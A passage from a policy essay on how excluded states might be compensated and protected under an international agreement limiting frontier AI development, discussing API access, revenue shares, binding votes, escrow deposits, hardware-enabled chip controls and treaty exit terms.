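The openness would have to be extreme. In Cotra (2026), *Total research transparency would be nice*, it means that, roughly speaking, anyone could see whatever an AI company's researchers can see and run any experiment they can run. Cotra likes the idea but doubts that it will happen in full, because governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to destroy most of the value of their intellectual property, and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. She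 expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the politics to "a fairy tale", and *Plan A*'s authors put the chance of anything like it happening at only 5 to 20 per cent.

Spreading the technology so widely also makes a breakdown more dangerous, since many more projects could start racing at once, with far more compute than exists today. The proposed remedy is to make new data centres easy for rivals to disable or destroy. Rivals would hold switches that could disable them, or each side would build them in third countries, where the other could destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada. A host country would get jobs, electricity grids and perhaps some compute, but it would also have a military target on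 its territory.

Even a common ceiling would not make countries equally rich. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese report on the plan, the scenario has the US government paying each American about $1 million a year by 2035 out of income from AI and robots. A government can make such payments only if it has AI and robots to tax, or a claim on the income from someone else's. *Plan A* would spread compute and robot factories to other countries, but a country with few of either would still need a share of the revenue.

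### Votes and joint ownership

Forms of compensation also differ in whether they change the balance of power. Benefit sharing, in this narrower sense, leaves the provider about as strong relative to the recipient as before. Power sharing makes the recipient significantly stronger, for example by giving it unmonitored use of the best models or a right to help decide what the builder states do with theirs. The line is blurred, since enough money that nobody can take back is also a kind of power. But the distinction helps explain why generous offers may fail. A state that gives up a serious AI programme has to consider that its partner might one day be far enough ahead to break every promise without suffering for it, and cheaper access does not reduce that risk.

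Many "seats at the table" give a country benefits but no power. It might get regular briefings, places for its scientists in safety research, or an invitation to suggest tests for new models. These could be useful, and the research places would let some of its people contribute. But they give the country power only if it can change a decision against the builder states' wishes.

Belfield's proposal for a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading AI companies shows that joint ownership can come with little joint control. The allies would help pay for data centres that might cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and would supply chips, talent and energy. He models the partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, which placed partner countries in three tiers according to what they paid and gave higher tiers more technology and earlier deliveries. He considers making decisions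 by consensus, one vote per state, or votes weighted by contribution, and concludes that each risks deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He thinks Washington would more likely make the decisions itself and notify or consult the others, who would have no explicit right to decide.

The allies would still have what Hirschman called voice and exit. They could complain, and if that failed, they could leave and take their contributions with them. This gives real influence to the Netherlands, which has ASML, and to Taiwan, which has TSMC, but much less to a country whose contribution the others could replace. Threatening to leave also gives allies less influence once the project has what it needs from them. During the Second World War, Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the American atomic bomb project, and after the war the United States denied them access to the bomb.

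Formal votes can also give partners no influence if the shares are badly arranged. Suppose a builder state has 52 per cent of the votes in a joint project, ten partners have 4.8 per cent each, and a simple majority decides. The partners hold nearly half the votes but can never change a decision. If decisions needed a two-thirds majority, the builder state would have to persuade at least four partners. Cutting its share to 40 per cent and giving each partner 6 per cent would also help under a simple majority, because the builder state would then need the support of two partners, and nine partners together could outvote it.

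Intelsat, the consortium that built a global network of communications satellites from the 1960s, is a partial precedent. Members had votes in proportion to their investment and use, but Bostrom notes that a second chamber gave each country one vote, and that the United States dominated at first but lost ground to the others over time. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours a joint project over both regulated private companies and a project led by the United Nations. It considers a UN project more legitimate but less feasible, and warns that adding participants could make secrets harder to keep. Joining could also be expensive. If a board seat required 1 per cent of a $100 billion project, the country of forty million would need $1 billion, or $25 per inhabitant. A builder state that wanted to compensate the country with power could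 give it the seat.

Whether a vote replaces the right to build depends on why the country wanted that right. The right let the country act alone, while a vote gives it a say in decisions about systems it could never have built. If it cared about how the leading models handle its language, its history or its patients, a vote on those models could be worth more than the freedom to train a mediocre one, and would truly replace that freedom. A vote on prices could likewise replace much of the country's bargaining power.

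A vote only partly compensates a country for giving up an independent defence. The country wants that defence in case its partners' interests conflict with its own, and if they do, the partners may outvote it. A veto would protect it better, but if every member had one, the project could hardly decide anything, including whether to shut down a dangerous model. Limiting each member's veto to decisions that would cut off its own essential services would avoid most of that problem. A vote also does not provide income or train engineers, so a country with a seat on the board would still need some of the other forms of compensation.

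### The payments side by side

| Payment | Losses it can make good | Losses it leaves | How easily the payer can withdraw it | Danger it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Everyday use; bargaining power, if the treaty caps the price | Independent defence, skills, influence over models | Within hours | Low, because the supplier can monitor and refuse |
| Weights held by a licensed national body | Everyday use, local adaptation | Ability to train a successor | Hard for the current model, easy for the next one | Moderate, mainly through theft |
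| Share of revenue | Lost taxes, profits and wages | Control, skills, standing | Easy for future payments, very hard for past ones | Low, though money can buy chips |
| Free or cheap shares | Lost profits, including those from a boom | Access to the best systems, usually control | Only by seizing shares or blocking dividends | Low |
| Narrow models and training below a limit | Skills, local languages, some chance to contribute | Frontier defence | Hard, unless the limit falls | Low at first, rising as methods improve |
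| Full technology transfer | Nearly all of them | Very little | Almost impossible once it works | High, if the ban is partial |
| Binding votes | Influence over models, prices and rules | Freedom to act alone, income, skills | Hard, if amendments need the members' consent | Low, though more people learn secrets |

Builder states can cite safety as a reason for keeping weights and training methods to themselves, and it is often a good reason. It is a much weaker reason for refusing to grant free shares or binding votes, which are hard to take back and do little to spread dangerous models. Granting them would mostly reduce the builder states' wealth and control. If a coalition offers only API access, which costs it little and which it can stop at any time, an excluded state can fairly ask how much of the offer's design is based on safety.

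## How far guarantees can protect excluded states

Whatever mix of services, money and votes the country of forty million accepts, it will want a reason to believe that the builder states will keep providing them. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), people commit themselves by making it impossible to break their word or by ensuring that they would lose a lot if they did. Guarantees of AI access can work either way. A supplier that would lose a lot by cutting off access will do so less often, but it still can. Someone who values non-domination wants the supplier to be unable to do so, and most of the guarantees on offer only increase what it would lose.

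### Company promises

On 30 April 2025, during a trade dispute between the United States and the European Union, Microsoft promised to contest in court any government's order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It said it would write this promise into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It also said it would store copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use that code if a court forced Microsoft to suspend services. Microsoft executives Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026) write in *One year on* that the promise is now legally binding and that the company has set up a partnership for crises with Delos Cloud, a German provider.

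A promise like this may discourage a government from issuing an order, because officials would expect a public lawsuit. But Microsoft promised to fight an order in court, not to disobey it. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm that follows the company, pointed out that the promise depends on American courts working lawfully. Microsoft had not explained what would happen if the administration ignored a ruling. Even a successful lawsuit could come too late to help. The June 2026 order to Anthropic took effect the same evening and ended within three weeks, before a court that needed a month could have ruled against it.

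The promise also covers cloud services in general, so an order against one AI model could leave every Microsoft data centre in Europe running. The Swiss copies offer stronger protection than the lawsuit because the partners could carry on without Microsoft's help. However, Microsoft's announcement mentions only its own code, and many models on its cloud belong to other companies. American export law can also apply to American technology already abroad, so a European partner that used the code against the US government's wishes might face penalties.

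### Treaty duties and deposits

A treaty that allowed cutoffs only on listed grounds would bind the supplier's government as well as its companies, and it could require the service to continue until independent arbitrators had ruled. The grounds would have to be narrow. Fortune (2026) reports that after the June suspension, the US commerce secretary said his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable 5 had "alignment" with American interests. If a treaty allowed cutoffs to serve American interests, a foreign hospital could hardly win a case against one. An exception for national security, which trade treaties often contain, would be almost as broad.

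Arbitrators also cannot force a powerful state to obey. Antigua and Barbuda won a case at the World Trade Organization against American restrictions on online gambling. In 2007 arbitrators capped its retaliation at $21 million a year, but the United States still did not open its market. Cutting trade with a much larger partner would have hurt Antigua more than the United States. The country of forty million would have the same difficulty if its only remedy were permission to retaliate.

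Builder states could deposit money with a neutral third party, which would pay it to an excluded state if arbitrators found that the builders had broken the treaty. The 1981 settlement of the Iranian hostage crisis is a partial precedent. An account that began with $1 billion of Iran's frozen assets paid Americans who won claims against Iran at a tribunal in The Hague. Iran had to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. The account paid many claims, but the tribunal ruled in 2000 that Iran had failed to refill it as required.

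Suppose the builder states deposit $20 billion and would gain $12 billion by breaking the treaty. If they think there is an 80 per cent chance that the arbitrators would take the deposit, they would expect to lose $16 billion of it by breaking the treaty, so they have a reason to comply. If they think the chance is only 50 per cent, they would expect to lose $10 billion of the deposit, leaving an expected net gain of $2 billion from breaking the treaty.

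The deposit would also have to remain a deterrent as AI advances. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could reassure its adversaries about powerful AI, and lists such deposits, known as escrow, among the more speculative methods. It warns that if AI makes a country enormously rich, a sum that looks large today may seem trivial later. Shares in AI companies would keep their deterrent value better than cash, as long as the builder states could not cancel them.

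Builder states could also deposit their models' weights with a third country, which would release them to the country of forty million if a supplier cut off its access. This would restore the service as well as punish the supplier. The arrangement resembles the IAEA's fuel bank, but the custodian would need a new deposit with every generation of models. A builder state could stop making deposits or put pressure on the custodian, and thieves would have one more place to steal the weights from. The receiving country would also need enough chips to run the models.

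### Local copies and several suppliers

Keeping the model weights on its own machines remains the country's best protection, as long as the supplier has not built in remote control. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel say Microsoft's customers can already run AI models on their own hardware, even without an outside connection. The supplier can still refuse to provide the next model, or new chips when the old ones fail.

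A stock of spare chips can keep the country's public services running for a while after deliveries stop. Suppose those services need 10,000 chips, the country owns 12,000, and a tenth of those still working fail each year. It would have 10,800 after one year without deliveries and 9,720 after two, so it would run short during the second year. If it had started with 15,000, it would run short during the fourth year, and its model would be several years old by then.

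Having several suppliers protects the country only if they are subject to different governments, and it may be hard to tell how many governments are involved. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It adds that such controls can cover software that sends requests to the model through an API. A French medical AI assistant that depends on an American model therefore gives the country no protection against an American order. Even a supplier with its own models may need American chips.

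The remaining suppliers also need spare capacity. If American companies handle 80 per cent of the country's requests and another supplier handles the rest, the country could not replace the American companies by having the other supplier double its output, which would cover only 40 per cent of requests. A contract for reserve capacity would help, provided that the supplier had not sold the same reserve to other countries.

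### Chips that a supplier could switch off

Builder states may agree to deliver chips only if they can check how recipients use them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a security processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case. In its simplest form, the processor would only provide evidence, such as proof that the chip had not been used in a large training run. If the owner refused to share the evidence, other states might retaliate, but the chip would keep working.

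The same kind of processor could also enforce rules. It might block training jobs above the treaty's limit, or run only with a licence that a government had digitally signed for that particular chip. Its software might also expire every three months, locking the chip until its owner installed the latest rules. If only a builder state could sign the licences or updates, it could shut down the country's hospital systems by no longer signing them. The country would then be about as exposed as if it used an API, even though it owned the chips and had the weights on its own soil.

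Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways to prevent such abuse. If a licence from any one of five states were enough, all five would have to refuse before a chip stopped. New rules could require the signatures of every major state or bloc, and smaller states could share one signature as a bloc. But someone must be able to extend the old software when the signatories cannot agree on new rules. If one state can grant an extension alone, it might publicly accept stricter rules while secretly keeping some of its own chips on the old ones. If an extension takes two states out of three, any two could threaten to let the third's chips expire.

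Hospitals would be better protected if their chips had a permanent, built-in permission to run models that the signatories had already found safe. The supplier would then lose its power over those uses. Aarne and Petrie compare this minimum set of permitted uses to a bill of rights, but they expect it to be very hard to build into early versions. A simpler option is to let owners decline updates, which would stop a supplier from adding an off switch after delivery. But it would also stop anyone from tightening the rules if a new danger appeared.

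The country should therefore ask for chips that only provide evidence, and have experts it trusts examine the design for hidden controls. The builder states would lose some security, because a government could claim that some of its chips had gone missing and use them in secret. Enforcement could also benefit the country, because chips that prevent anyone from copying a model's weights or removing its safeguards could make builder states willing to share a model they would otherwise keep at home. Aarne and Petrie think such chips could do this while letting the recipient use the model privately and leaving the supplier unable to take it back.

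### Getting the right to build back

A treaty could lift the ban on building for any country whose benefits stop. The Vienna Convention already allows a state specially affected by a serious breach to suspend a treaty between itself and the state at fault, but an explicit clause would leave less room for argument. For instance, a country might regain the right to build if it received less than 95 per cent of the promised service for thirty days.

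The nuclear agreement of 2015, which limited Iran's enrichment of uranium in return for relief from sanctions, gave Iran a similar right to stop complying if the sanctions returned. The United States left the agreement and restored its sanctions in 2018. Iran could restart because it had kept its engineers and thousands of centrifuges, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, well above the level it had reached before the agreement. Restarting did not bring back the promised benefits, and Iran's legal argument did not protect it from attack. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in 2025.

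The country of forty million might not be able to restart. Suppose it has 300 engineers who can train large models, and it loses 15 per cent of them each year without replacing them. After ten years it would have about 59. Its chips would be obsolete, and the builder states might refuse to sell it new ones. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reports that companies have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months, and that the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt centre allows twelve. Those companies already had experienced staff and a supply of chips. A country that had lost both could need years, and its hospitals would have no good replacement in the meantime.

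To be able to exercise the right, the country would have to keep engineers in practice and maintain a working cluster of modern chips, enough electricity and usable training data. Training SK Telecom's A.X K1, for example, used 1,536 chips, which would cost about $48 million at 2025 prices. Replacing a quarter of them each year would cost $12 million, and employing 200 engineers at $150,000 each would cost another $30 million. The total of $42 million a year, excluding electricity and buildings, is roughly what a 5 per cent share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue would bring the country. Between emergencies, the cluster could run models for public services and train smaller ones below the treaty's limit.

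If the benefits stopped, the country could repeat a training run of that size in about 73 days. The resulting model would be well behind the frontier, but no foreign government could withdraw it. The supplier could still cut the country off, but doing so would do less harm and would release the country from the ban. The prospect of that release would deter a builder state only if it cared whether the country started building again. It would probably care more if the country were South Korea than if it were one with no serious AI companies.

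A country would need a computing cluster to use its right to build, but having one would also make it easier to cheat. Inspectors who came every three months could miss a 73-day training run, so builder states would want continuous evidence from the chips. They might also object that ending the ban to punish a broken promise would make the whole world less safe. The treaty could partly meet this objection by raising the country's training limit instead of removing it. It would also have to let the country keep its cluster, whereas the MIRI draft would require a state that withdrew to help make its chips unusable.

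### Fixed terms and notice periods

A time limit would let the country reconsider the bargain without waiting for a breach. Finke examined earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found none that set conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly covered states that wanted to leave early.

Finke recommends that an agreement to limit frontier AI last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit on training. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe disruption to society and AI systems that escape control. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

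Finke has in mind an agreement that sets the same limit for NATO members and China. In a bargain that exempts the builder states, the excluded states' leverage would depend largely on what happens when the parties disagree about renewal. If the ban then ended, builder states would need the excluded states' consent every few years, so they would have a reason to keep the benefits good. If the ban continued automatically, excluded states would lose that leverage, as states without nuclear weapons did when the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent in 1995.

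Letting the ban end has risks too. Finke notes that developers who expected an agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand. Builder states would be best prepared because they would never have stopped building. A ban that expired while the danger was still growing could also leave everyone less safe, including the country that had refused to renew it. One compromise would be to extend the safety limits for two years but make builder states obey them too until the parties agreed on new terms.

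Finke chose a notice period of four months so that members could respond in time if a state outside the agreement acquired enough chips to catch up. That may be far too short for a country that relies on a supplier. If the country needed 18 months to build a replacement, it would go 14 months without the service. A supplier should therefore have to give much longer notice before stopping a service than a state gives before leaving the ban.

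States also usually judge for themselves what counts as an extraordinary event. The United States cited threats from terrorists and hostile governments when it gave notice that it would leave its 1972 missile defence treaty with the Soviet Union, and it left in 2002. Finke rates this kind of clause as good for sovereignty but poor for verifiability. It would preserve the builder states' freedom to leave as well as the excluded states', so the treaty should say that a supplier who leaves still owes the deliveries it has already promised.

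### When nobody can punish a broken promise

Deposits, arbitration and the threat to resume building work only if someone can penalise a builder state for breaking its word. A builder state with a decisive lead in AI could be so wealthy and well defended that sanctions and lost deposits no longer mattered to it. A country that gave up its own programme today would then depend entirely on that state's goodwill.

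Patell and Guest examine a more extreme version of this fear, in which the United States uses its lead to threaten other countries' survival. They give two reasons why promises made beforehand may not reassure anyone. First, the balance of power shifts, so penalties that deter a state now may not deter it later. An aggressive government could keep its promises until it was strong enough to break them. Second, new leaders take office, and leaders who were sincere when they had little to gain from breaking a promise may change their minds when they have a great deal to gain.

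They doubt that a decisive lead is certain, or even possible. A state with such a lead over a nuclear power would have to be able to survive retaliation, which would require several very difficult technical advances. Adversaries who are unsure whether the lead will arrive, or how long it will last, may need only moderate reassurance. This is less comforting for the country of forty million, which has no nuclear weapons and whose hospitals a supplier can cut off without defeating its army. A builder state may already be able to break a promise to a small country with little risk to itself, even if it could not safely do the same to China.

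An excluded country could give up the right to build in small steps. Suppose it would lose 100 by giving up that right, and it does so in five equal stages, each in return for a benefit worth 20. If the supplier cheats at any stage, the country loses 20 instead of 100. The country could stop its largest training runs first and keep its chips and engineers until the supplier had performed for several years. This works as long as both sides can go back to where they were. But if the builder state keeps improving its models while the country stands still, the country's programme loses value between stages, and restarting it becomes a weaker threat. The steps would protect the country better if the builder states also accepted a limit on improving their models until the last stage.

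Another reply is to share control before anyone has a decisive lead. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a measure that makes the feared action difficult or impossible. Aarne and Petrie describe several arrangements that could work this way. Each bloc of states could hold a switch that disabled much of the others' AI hardware, or the blocs could divide chip production so that none could make advanced chips alone. They could also agree not to deploy new models without sharing them with each other. Under these arrangements, a builder state that broke its promises would immediately lose something it needed, so the penalty would work even if the state didn't care about its reputation.

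Aarne and Petrie also use a simple model to ask when two rival blocs would keep such an agreement. Suppose keeping it is worth 100 to each bloc, winning a race is worth 150, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. A bloc that broke the agreement first and had a 75 per cent chance of winning would expect 112.5 with no danger of catastrophe. With a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe, it would expect 99 and do better to comply. Their own calculations give a similar threshold of around 10 per cent. But if the bloc were certain to win unless a catastrophe occurred, it would prefer to comply only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded one in three. An agreement that holds between rivals of similar strength can therefore fail once one of them is far ahead.

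Shared control can also fail for technical and political reasons. A state might find a flaw that lets it unlock its own chips, then refuse to sign updates for everyone else's. The major blocs might protect one another and ignore other states. A switch held only by the United States and China would not protect the country of forty million if the two agreed to cut it off. Its best protection would be to share control, with other excluded states, of a signature that both powers needed. Using the signature would have to require votes from enough of those states that no single member could sell it.

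The major powers will not need excluded states' cooperation forever. Aarne and Petrie argue that states falling behind should bargain while they still have military and economic leverage, and should ask for a real balance of power over AI. They expect leading states to prefer a promise not to threaten anyone, because that would let them keep their lead. Excluded states should therefore ask for shared control before they stop building, while the builder states still want their cooperation.
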